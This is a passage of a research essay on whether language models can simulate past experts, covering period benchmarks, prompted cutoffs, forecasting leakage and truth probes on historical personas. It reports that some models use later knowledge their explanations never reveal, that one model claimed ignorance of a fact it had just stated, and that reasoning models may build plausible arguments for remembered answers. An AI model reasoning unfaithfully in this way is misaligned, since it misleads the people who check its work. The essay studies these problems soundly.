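| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, scores an almost perfect 99.3 for date fidelity but only 71.4 for writing new passages. A model can evidently get the style of a decade right and still write things that don't fit the author it is imitating. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, raising its date fidelity by 33 points but lowering its score for knowledge and inference by 6.

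Human readers agreed with the automated ranking of answers 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Each 10-point gap between two models' writing scores adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. A reader would therefore choose GPT-6 Astra's answer over GPT-4o's about 73% of the time.

To test whether the contexts mattered, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 questions with contexts taken from other questions. Its score fell by about 14 points for writing new passages, 6 for filling gaps, and 7 for knowledge and inference, so the model clearly uses what it is told about the author. But it still wrote better passages with the wrong context than GPT-4.1 did with the right one, probably because the questions also contain a good deal of information about the period.

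### Why the vintage model wins one way and loses the other

Talkie scores highest when the researchers measure the probability that models give to authentic answers. On questions that call for new passages, the version without chat training gave the highest probability to an authentic answer 24.9% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. Much of this gap comes from style. An 1888 medical textbook states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model wrote that the "primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation". Talkie learned from prose like the textbook's, but a model trained mostly on recent text may give the modern wording a higher probability even when the question is about 1888.

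The wording can carry a belief as well. "Real cause" implies that there is only one cause, and "primary driver" avoids saying so.

Free writing also requires the model to understand a complicated request, keep the named author in mind and compose an answer that meets several conditions. Talkie is fairly small, and its chat version often fails even to fill a gap properly. It doesn't keep to one date either. The historian Benjamin Breen asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860 (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Res Obscura, 2026). In one reply to another question, it named Buchanan as the American president.

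A researcher who wants to know a period's consensus would learn more from the probabilities a model assigns to statements than from its free writing, if models were good enough at assigning them. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a statement from a 1910 conduct book and seeing how its probability changes as the date or nationality in the context changes. No model they tested is reliable enough for that yet. Free writing shows only that a model can produce at least one suitable answer. The past-expert test relies on free writing, so even a perfect imitation of one physician would not tell us how many physicians agreed.

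### Caricature

The best models still exaggerate the differences between past and present. In *Chronologic*, models made characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't have, and sometimes made women extremely pious. Underwood and colleagues call this a "Wardour Street" coloration, after the London street once known for imitation antiques. A model answering as a physician from the past might similarly mention miasma too often.

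Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, tried to measure exaggeration directly. They had GPT-4o describe each of 197 events twice, once as someone directly affected and once as someone at a distance, such as an official or a campaigner. They scored how far the language of each account leaned towards the persona and away from the event. The average score was 0.458 for the directly affected personas and 0.384 for the distant ones, and models from two other companies showed a similar gap.

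These figures are weak evidence about physicians in 1840, because all the events took place between 2000 and 2025. The researchers also didn't compare the accounts with what real people said. Part of the gap may be accurate. For example, one event was a gold mine collapse in Afghanistan, and a survivor would presumably talk more about personal experience than a government official would.

### Does it help to know how things turned out?

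Researchers disagree about how to make simulations of the past more authentic. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that a model must be "structurally incapable of knowing the present". Underwood and colleagues suspect that historical knowledge and self-criticism will help more than ignorance of the present. They showed each model its own low-scoring answers, each paired with an authentic one. Models trained to reason at length before answering picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, so they could often recognise pastiche they had failed to avoid.

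The models could also give sensible reasons for their judgments. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected a sentence about dress sleeves, supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. Its reason was that the sentence named no fabric or type of sleeve, which readers needed to know to ask for them in a shop.

Underwood and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that understanding the past means combining its outlook with our own (a "fusion of horizons"), since nobody can recover a past free of later influence. The scores so far support them, because writing scores nearly tripled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, and both models knew about the present.

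But making a simulation convincing is a different goal from keeping later knowledge out of it. Suppose a model drafts the answer about rifled guns, then removes the phrase "until rifled technology matures further" because it hints at the future. The new answer sounds more like 1861, but the model used information about later artillery to write it. A reader could no longer see the leakage, and a tester would find it harder to work out what the model had inferred from the evidence of 1861.

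### A quiz book from 1940

In *If I Could Turn Back Time*, Bungum, Huang and Kashar (2025) graded models against the answers in a 1940 Norwegian quiz book of 1,000 questions. They told each model to use only knowledge from before that year. The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 85.0%, while the smallest version got 1.6%.

Some of the book's questions have different answers today than they did in 1940. The Soviet Union was then larger than the United States and Canada together, but no country is today. When asked for the most famous German writers at the start of the last century, the largest DeepSeek-R1 named Rilke and George, who were active in the early 1900s. In 1940, "the last century" meant the 1800s, so it should have named Goethe and Schiller. Other questions, such as what hedgehogs eat and which marsupials are largest, have the same answers now as they did then. A score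 of 85% therefore reflects general knowledge as well as any ability to answer from the standpoint of 1940.

Old vocabulary caused some of the errors. For example, DeepSeek-R1 named a strongman when asked for Norway's strongest lighthouse, because the Norwegian word *fyr* can mean either "lighthouse" or "guy".

At least one answer was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. The quiz book gives 250 years as the time England had held Gibraltar. The true figure in 1940 was 236, and DeepSeek-R1's answer of 227 was closer. The mark is fair if the aim is to reproduce what the book's author believed, but it shows that a test of period belief can penalise a model for being more accurate than that belief.

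### Style, belief and reasoning

A model can sound like a period without sharing its outlook. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts an answer as inhabiting a past era only if it speaks as a person living then and applies that person's worldview to the substance of the question. Old-fashioned vocabulary isn't enough, and neither is a remark such as "the telegraph was invented in 1837". A reply that mentioned "lying-in women" but attributed childbed fever to streptococci would have only the style of 1840. One that blamed vitiated fluids in plain modern English would at least state a belief of the time.

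Reasoning from the evidence of a period is harder to test. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five tests of historical ability and found that models did much worse on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. Hutchinson takes this as a sign that recognising a historical pattern is different from reasoning about history. *Chronologic* includes inference questions, but their answers were already known at the time. One, from an 1895 Scottish textbook, is to calculate the force on a handle that will move part of a lathe. A modern engineer would get the same answer as the textbook, 13.36 pounds.

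A careful reader reasoning from the evidence about childbed fever would start with something like Roberton's letter about the midwife. Before concluding that she carried the disease, the reader would check whether her patients had anything else in common, such as living in a district with bad drains. *Chronologic* takes its answers from period texts, so a model couldn't get credit for a correct conclusion that nobody had yet written down.

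## Can a prompt make a model set aside what was learned later?

A model can convincingly imitate an expert from 1840 and still depend on the later work of Semmelweis and Pasteur. A tester can try to prevent this with a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing learned after an earlier date. People often find such an instruction hard to follow, and psychologists were studying why long before language models existed.

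### People who know how it ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff asked students in Israel to read short descriptions of real events, such as Britain's campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence that gave the outcome. On average, this raised the probability they assigned to that outcome by 10.8 percentage points.

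In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students how each event had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know. A third experiment was closer to the past-expert test, because the students had to guess how other, uninformed students had answered. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

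Learning the outcome also changed which facts the students considered important. Those who read that Britain had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told to ignore the victory thought they would have seen the remark's importance without knowing that Britain had won.

Later studies of people give mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who had learned an outcome lowered their average estimate for it from 58.85% to 49.22% when the researchers asked them to judge as if they did not know it. People can therefore sometimes correct for knowledge they still have.

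Prompting a language model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date doesn't change its weights. At most, the model will comply by giving the answers that someone without the later knowledge would give. It would be ignorant of that knowledge only if its weights didn't contain it.

### Giving the older answer

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote two prompts telling a model that its memory ended on 31 December of a chosen year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later. They tried these on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B with three sets of questions:

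- The 675 factual questions have answers that changed at a known date. With a cutoff of 2022, for example, the president of the United States should be Joe Biden.
- The 303 semantic questions ask for the meaning of words that are new or have changed. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- The 689 counterfactual questions are about things that a later event affected indirectly. A model with a cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, as planned, although the pandemic delayed them until 2021.

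On average, the prompts succeeded on 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. The models could usually set aside a later fact when asked about it directly, but rarely when they also had to undo its effects on something else.

But success here only means that the model switched to the older answer or, for the words, that its definition moved closer to the older meaning. A model with full access to what it learned about the pandemic can still give the older answer by using the fact that the organisers had planned the Games for 2020. That access may even help it identify which event to leave out.

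Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, raised the success rate with two additions to one of these prompts. In "self-recall", the model first writes one sentence stating its cutoff. In "question-recall", it first writes one sentence about relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. They counted an answer to a counterfactual question as correct only if the model chose the right period answer from four options. GPT-4o scored 0.505 with the original prompt and 0.664 with self-recall followed by question-recall. When they instead told it to think step by step, its score fell to 0.251, perhaps because reasoning about the question brought up later facts.

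These scores depend heavily on which questions researchers use and how they ask them. With the same cutoff prompt, GPT-4o avoided the modern answer to 14% of the counterfactual questions in the first study and 57% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, and offered four options instead of two.

Some of their examples show that a model can answer correctly while still showing knowledge of later events. One question, with a cutoff at the end of 2020, was whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. Thinking step by step, a model wrote that the country's assembly had voted for this on June 9, 2021. It then wrote, "I do not have information about events that occurred after this date", and answered "No", which counts as a success.

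Another question asks when YouTube launched its Partner Program, with a cutoff at the end of 2004. The answer marked as correct is "Never launched", and one model explained its choice by writing, "As of 2004, YouTube had not introduced a Partner Program". YouTube was founded in 2005, so a model that knew nothing from after 2004 would never have heard of it.

Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They kept only events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, then set a cutoff zero to nine years before each event and asked the model whether the event had ever occurred. The right answer was always "No". The original prompt succeeded 67% of the time when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and 75% when it fell nine years earlier. The combined recall prompt averaged 89.5%. Step-by-step thinking helped here, raising the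 average from 72% to 82%, so its effect depends on the kind of question. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

### Leakage depends on the task

The past-expert test usually just gives the model a role and a date. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that only set a date with prompts that also told the model not to use later information. They distinguished leakage from memorization, in which a model has learned a later fact but might not use it. In their tests of stock prices and event dates, they counted only items the model could recall when no cutoff applied, because a model can't leak a price it never learned.

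The table gives the leakage rate in per cent, first for a prompt that only sets the date, then for one that also tells the model not to use later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price one year after the cutoff | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Date of an unpredictable event one week after the cutoff | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
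| Date of an unpredictable event one year after the cutoff | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
| Facts about a topic from before the cutoff | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| Notable research papers from before the cutoff | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

The explicit instruction greatly reduced leakage for share prices. It didn't help with lists of research papers, where the leakage rate rose for two of the models and barely changed for the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn what a paper is about better than they learn when it appeared. If so, a model may leak because it can't identify which of its knowledge is too recent. Gao and colleagues explain some of the failures they found in a similar way, pointing out that much training text carries no date.

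The improvement on share prices is also less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues counted a forecast as leaked if it came within 3% of the actual price, so a model could pass by forecasting badly. To check for this, they compared the forecasts with those of human analysts. GPT-4o's forecasts differed from the analysts' by an average of $72 when the prompt only set a date, and by $491 when it ruled out later information. With the second prompt, GPT-4o avoided the true price but didn't predict what an informed person would have predicted at the time.

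### Forecasting from a pretended date

A forecast can show whether later knowledge has moved a model part of the way towards the outcome, whereas a multiple-choice question can show only whether the model chose the older answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Of these, 201 had been settled before every model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends), so the models had probably seen the answers and had to simulate ignorance. The other 276 had been settled after all of the cutoffs, so the models did not know the outcomes.

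The researchers used the Brier score, which is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked and the two groups of questions were equally hard, the models would have had similar scores on both.

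With no instruction, the models did far better on the questions settled before their cutoffs. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models find heavily reported events, such as elections, harder to suppress.

A difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' worse scores on the later questions. Human forecasters on Metaculus, judged on their predictions from the first two weeks of each question, scored almost the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243). After the cutoff instruction, the nine models still had an average gap of about 0.07, several times larger than the human gap.

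Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, all settled in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ended around the end of that year, scored 0.136, where lower is better. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions settled after both models' cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 against 0.21, so general ability doesn't explain its advantage on the 2024 questions.

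### Did the models remember the outcomes?

DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage might still come from something other than memorised outcomes, because its training texts also contained more background about late 2024. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five flagship models only on questions settled after the models' training had stopped. Four of them did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061, although none could have memorised an answer. Training legitimately gives a model more background on periods near its cutoff, and this background becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone, however many there are, can't separate this effect from leakage.

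Their largest false alarm is nearly as big as the gap of 0.07 that remained in Li and colleagues' experiment. That gap could also arise because a question settled in 2023 is closer to the pretended date of January 2023 than one settled in 2025, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly should do better on it.

The best evidence for remembered outcomes is that the scores changed suddenly. In Li and colleagues' quarterly results, GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 around its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 around January 2025. Fading background knowledge and growing distance from the pretended date should change scores gradually, but knowledge of outcomes stops at the cutoff. One of Zhang and Stadie's methods uses the same reasoning and treats a jump at the cutoff as leakage. However, the quarterly results cover only two models, and the exact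 share of the gap that comes from remembered outcomes is uncertain.

This uncertainty matters less for a prompted cutoff than for a test of forecasting skill. If information about the political background of 2023 and 2024 improves a model's performance, the model is still using information it was instructed to leave out.

A small amount of leakage is enough to improve a forecast considerably. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast, h, and the outcome, y:

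p = (1 − w)h + wy

Here w is the strength of the pull towards the outcome, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for a fully remembered answer. The error p − y equals (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest forecaster's score. If an event happens and an honest forecaster gave it a probability of 0.4, the forecaster's score is 0.36. A model that moves halfway towards the outcome (w = 0.5) gives 0.7 and scores 0.09, which is three quarters lower.

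We can roughly estimate the pull by putting Li and colleagues' averages into this formula. The models scored about 0.24 on questions whose answers they couldn't have known and, with the cutoff instruction, about 0.17 on questions whose answers they had probably seen. If leakage caused all of that difference, and the pull was the same for every question, then (1 − w)² was about 0.71 and w about 0.16. A pull of that size would raise a forecast from 0.30 to 0.41 for an event that happened. The result is only illustrative, but someone who saw only the 0.41 forecast couldn't tell that it had been 0.30.

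### Clean reasoning

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leakage in the models' reasoning. They split each explanation into single claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. When the prompt only gave a date, later information made up 5.2% of the weighted reasoning for Qwen3.5, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions settled after the models' cutoffs, where the models had no later knowledge to leak, the figures were 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The method therefore detects real leakage, but only a small amount.

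The researchers also had each model review its own answer. For Qwen3.5, this reduced the leaked share from 5.2% to 1.6%, but accuracy (1 minus the Brier score) barely changed, from 80.5% to 79.9%. Either the removed claims had mattered little or the model was still using later knowledge without stating it.

Li and colleagues found signs that models use later knowledge without stating it. They had GPT-4o check whether the models' explanations referred to anything after the pretended date, and human readers agreed with its verdicts on 94% of a sample of 36. When the models had a cutoff instruction, more than 98% of the explanations contained no such reference, yet the gap in forecasting scores remained. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024. It cited historical cases suggesting roughly 10–20%, then gave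 4%. A cautious forecaster might have lowered the estimate in the same way, so this case proves little by itself.

Some leaks were obvious from the explanation. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had already ratified, and gave a probability of 1. An explanation without such errors shows that the model kept later information out of its text, but only the forecasts can show whether it used that information.

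### Are reasoning models better or worse at this?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. With the same prompt, Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of the counterfactual questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48%, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found a larger remaining gap for three reasoning models (0.086) than for six other models (0.064). When they asked all the models to explain their reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others.

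The studies measure different things, and both results can be right. The question about the Olympics had a definite answer at the time, and reasoning helps a model work it out from the four-year cycle and the published plans. The model can do this while still remembering the pandemic, as the El Salvador example showed. A forecasting question has no such answer, so the model must choose between probabilities such as 0.1 and 0.2, and a remembered outcome can influence that choice. A model may be good at working out what people expected in 2018 and still give forecasts that are too accurate.

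Li and colleagues go further and suggest that training teaches reasoning models to build respectable arguments for answers they remember. Their comparison is too loose to establish this. The reasoning group consisted of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, while the other group included much smaller models, which probably remembered fewer outcomes. The other group also included the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

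Most of these experiments used models released in 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cutoff tests on the flagship models of late 2026. Better models may follow a cutoff more carefully, but they may also have more later knowledge to set aside. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that larger models memorise more about the world and so carry a higher risk of leakage. The most recent evidence is somewhat reassuring for forecasting tests. In August 2026, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage at one cutoff and no significant leakage in five other comparisons that had looked suspicious. But they were correcting scores for leakage, not testing whether a prompt could prevent it, and they caution that their method can miss small effects.

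### Avoiding the problem

Researchers who build forecasting tests increasingly choose questions that a model can't have seen. *WorldReasoner* (2026) leaves out any question that opened before the model's recorded cutoff, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses only models whose training stopped before its questions begin. These tests rely on the model not knowing the answers, rather than on it following an instruction to ignore them. This method can't be used to ask a modern model about 1840, because everything that doctors later discovered about childbed fever came before the model's cutoff.

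Developers can also try to remove a fact from the weights themselves, which is called unlearning. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, report that a model can often recover such a fact by reasoning from related knowledge that remains. They get better results by also removing the facts that support it. For childbed fever, those would include germ theory, streptococcus, antiseptic surgery and the reason surgeons wear gloves, so a developer would have to remove much of modern medicine to make the model ignorant of the disease's cause.

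### A leak in the physician's answer

Suppose a tester adds a strict cutoff to the prompt about childbed fever. A modern model will probably avoid the word "streptococcus", since models did better when the later fact was obvious and, in most of the tests, when it came long after the cutoff. But the tester wants to know how the model weighs the evidence of 1840, which is more like making a forecast than answering a question about dates.

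The model's training has already linked that evidence to its outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the same problem with financial news. Training texts include both a report that a company has taken a loan and later articles about the rise in its share price, so the model learns the two together. Roberton's letter about the midwife reached many later readers through Holmes, who quoted it to prove contagion. A physician who opened the *London Medical Gazette* in January 1840 found it among many letters on other subjects. A model may single out the letter because it has learned what came later, just as Fischhoff's students noticed the officers' caution because they knew the outcome.

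This kind of leakage may not show in the wording. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence in 1840 would give a probability of 0.30 that attendants are the main carriers of the disease, and experts today would say 0.99. With a pull of 0.16 toward the modern figure, the model would give 0.41. It might then describe contagion as a serious possibility where a physician of the time would have called it doubtful, and every fact it cited could still come from before 1840.

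Someone might take this as a sign that the model has found the truth and can't help revealing it. The formula shows why that doesn't follow. In a forecasting test, y is what actually happened, because newspapers recorded who won the election. For a medical question, the training texts contain what later doctors concluded. If c is the probability that they would give, the leaked answer is

p = (1 − w)h + wc

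The truth affects p only through c. Leakage improves the answer where later doctors are right and worsens it where they are wrong. A leaked correct answer about childbed fever therefore shows that the later consensus is in the weights, which we already knew. A belief-simulator that follows instructions imperfectly would leak in the same way, so the answer doesn't show that the model found the truth.

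Fischhoff's first experiment tested this directly, because most of the students who read an outcome read a false one. Britain won the war of 1814 against the Gurkhas, but students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38.4% chance of victory, compared with 21.3% among students who did not know the result.

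## Does a model come to hold a past expert's false beliefs when it voices them?

A model answering as a physician in 1840 might keep its modern view of childbed fever while it writes about corrupted fluids, or the role might change what it treats as true. Its answers would look the same either way, so researchers have examined models' internal activity while the models play historical figures. A prompt seems to change what a model writes far more than it changes this activity, while heavier training can begin to change both. But the researchers' main instrument, the truth probe, is trained to identify what is true using labels that people supply.

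### How a truth probe works

A language model turns each token in a sentence into a long list of numbers and revises that list in each of its layers. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. A truth probe is a simple formula that scores how closely a statement's activation resembles those of true statements.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, developed the method and the collection of statements that later work on role-play adopted. One version of their probe works like this:

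1. The researchers write simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activation at the full stop, where the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence.
3. They average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻). The difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a direction that points from false towards true.
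4. To read a new statement, they subtract the overall average from its activation, multiply each remaining number by the matching number in θ, and add up the products. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts this sum, z, into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). Subtracting the overall average from a new statement's activation of (2.5, 4) gives (0.5, 3). Its raw score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The second number has no effect because its average was the same for true and false statements. Another common version, logistic regression, searches for the weights that best separate the two groups instead of subtracting averages.

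Marks and Tegmark tested the probes on LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers distinguished correct from incorrect Spanish translations more than 95% of the time. The probes were also measuring more than how likely a sentence was. In the largest model, "France" was the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false.

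They also changed the activations to test whether the model used this direction. When they added θ to the activations of false translations, the model became much more likely to label them true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it is about true statements, the best result for the middle-sized model was 0.85. They had trained the probe in that test on statements about cities, so the direction wasn't specific to one subject.

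### Fifteen historical personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used truth probes to study role-play. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the central tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The models played ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

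For each persona, the researchers had another model write 120 statements in each of several categories. Half were about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the period. The results below depend mainly on four categories.

| Category | True today? | Would the persona have accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | No | Yes |
| Era-false | No | No |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes |
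| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No |

"The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is an era-believed statement for Darwin in 1882. Germ theory would be era-disbelieved for someone who lived before the 1850s. The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements on similar topics. Both kinds are false today, so if a role affects their scores differently, the cause is probably the persona's attitude to the statements.

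The researchers trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. They then induced the personas by several methods. The simplest was a prompt that described the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. The Darwin prompt, for example, ruled out knowledge of genetics and DNA. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 questions with answers that another model had written in character.

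The deepest method, character training, started from a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that followed this description over its own out-of-character answers, then trained it on self-descriptions in the persona's voice.

### What the personas would defend

When asked about the character's name, birthplace, period, occupation and most important person, Llama stayed in character 100% of the time when prompted to play the character and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning.

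To test how firmly a model held a persona's beliefs, the researchers presented a claim as the model's own and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned personas defended 14.2% of era-believed claims, compared with 64.9% of era-true claims and 0.5% of era-false ones. They often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so they hadn't simply dropped the role. After character training, Llama defended 62% of era-believed claims and 13.5% of era-false ones.

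In a second test, the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on the earlier claim. The fine-tuned personas reasoned from claims believed in their era 34.5% of the time, and the character-trained personas did so 70.1% of the time.

These results suggest that the fine-tuned model was only playing a part, but its training may have given it little chance to learn false beliefs. All 15 personas answered the same 300 questions, one of which asked for a smell that takes them back somewhere. Questions that suit both Thucydides and a radio engineer probably rarely bring up false beliefs specific to one expert's time, such as belief in the aether.

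The challenge also invoked experts. A model that simulates today's experts should abandon claims they reject and defend claims they accept. A model that tracks truth should do the same, because the claims believed in the persona's era are false. The difference between 14.2% and 64.9% therefore shows that the model distinguished the persona's errors from accepted facts, but it isn't evidence for one kind of model over the other.

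### How a false belief can have a protection gap of +0.86

The researchers' main measure from the probe is the protection gap:

gap = (change in the era-believed score) − (change in the era-false score)

Under prompting, the gap was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas. The gap is the difference between two falls in the probe's raw score, which has no upper limit, so +0.86 does not show that the model had come most of the way to accepting the persona's beliefs. The table shows the average changes in raw score at an earlier layer, for which the researchers break the results down by category.

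| Statements | Change under prompting | Change under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| Era-false | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Era-true | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Simple truths of any period | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |

At this layer, the prompting gap is −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. The era-believed statements moved down, away from the truth, but by less than the era-false ones, which had started with nearly the same score.

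The chat format alone shifts the raw scores, so their general fall probably doesn't mean that the model became sceptical of everything. The differences between categories are more informative. Under prompting, scores for era-true statements fell by 0.70 more than scores for era-believed ones, so the model's internal activity separated the period's truths from its errors less clearly. The role evidently affected that activity somewhat, even though it didn't make the persona's beliefs look true.

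For fine-tuning, the researchers also used a calibrated scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones 1. After training, era-believed statements scored 0.43 and era-true statements 0.86. Training had raised the era-believed score by only 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38. These false statements therefore scored more than a third of the way from false to true even without a persona, perhaps because they sound plausible.

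Some of the protection also had little to do with the particular person. In another condition, the researchers gave Llama a set of 32 questions and answers about a persona's life without naming the persona, and the gap at the earlier layer was 0.88. Facts about other personas produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopaedia-style facts produced one of 0.33. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap. For Llama at least, much of the effect may come from a historical setting in general.

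Character training had a deeper effect, but its measured size depends on the probe. The calibrated protection gap was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the altered model, but only 0.04 with the original probe, because training had rotated the direction that separates true from false. Removing the direction linked to the persona's endorsement left most of the larger gap in place. Character-trained Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

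For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious more generally. In Llama, this training raised the calibrated scores of falsehoods that denied atrocities or praised their perpetrators by 0.28, whereas persona fine-tuning raised the scores of statements believed in the persona's era by 0.05.

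### Truth and endorsement

A truth probe might partly detect what the persona would say. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate statements that people in the persona's era believed from statements they considered false. This second probe was right 95.2% of the time, so the model's activations contained information about what each persona would endorse.

The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite ones. That is no further from 0 than expected for two random directions. The truth probe scored era-believed statements at −1.10 and era-false ones at −0.97, far below the +0.41 for era-true statements. The model therefore appears to have separate internal features for "the persona would endorse this" and "this is true".

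This is good evidence that the truth probe does not just measure the persona's opinions. But it is less striking than it may seem, because an activation contains thousands of numbers, and two directions in a space that large are usually almost at right angles.

The comparison also involves only past beliefs. A simulator of today's experts would need one feature for what Darwin accepted and another for what experts accept now, and these could easily lie in unrelated directions. To test whether a model separates truth from present consensus, researchers would have to compare "this is true" with "today's experts accept this" on correctly labelled statements where the two differ. This experiment had no such statements.

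### The labels come from today's consensus

The instructions for writing Darwin's false beliefs required statements that were "Objectively FALSE by modern scientific/historical consensus" and excluded anything still debatable. The probe experiment therefore uses the same selection by hindsight that weakens the past-expert test.

The probe's training statements have the same problem. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledged that these can't distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed". Like the direct translator and the human simulator, a probe that reads truth and one that reads consensus would therefore get the same penalty on all 1,600 training statements, and they would also classify statements about the aether the same way.

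Levinstein and Herrmann had already written, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), that a probe is "learning to predict the label, not the actual truth-value". They listed other properties it might learn to detect, including "true and commonly believed", "asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can rule out some of these with better training statements, but not all, because they can only use statements they can label correctly. A probe trained on labels from the Paris authorities of 1858 would have learned to score Semmelweis's idea about doctors' hands as false.

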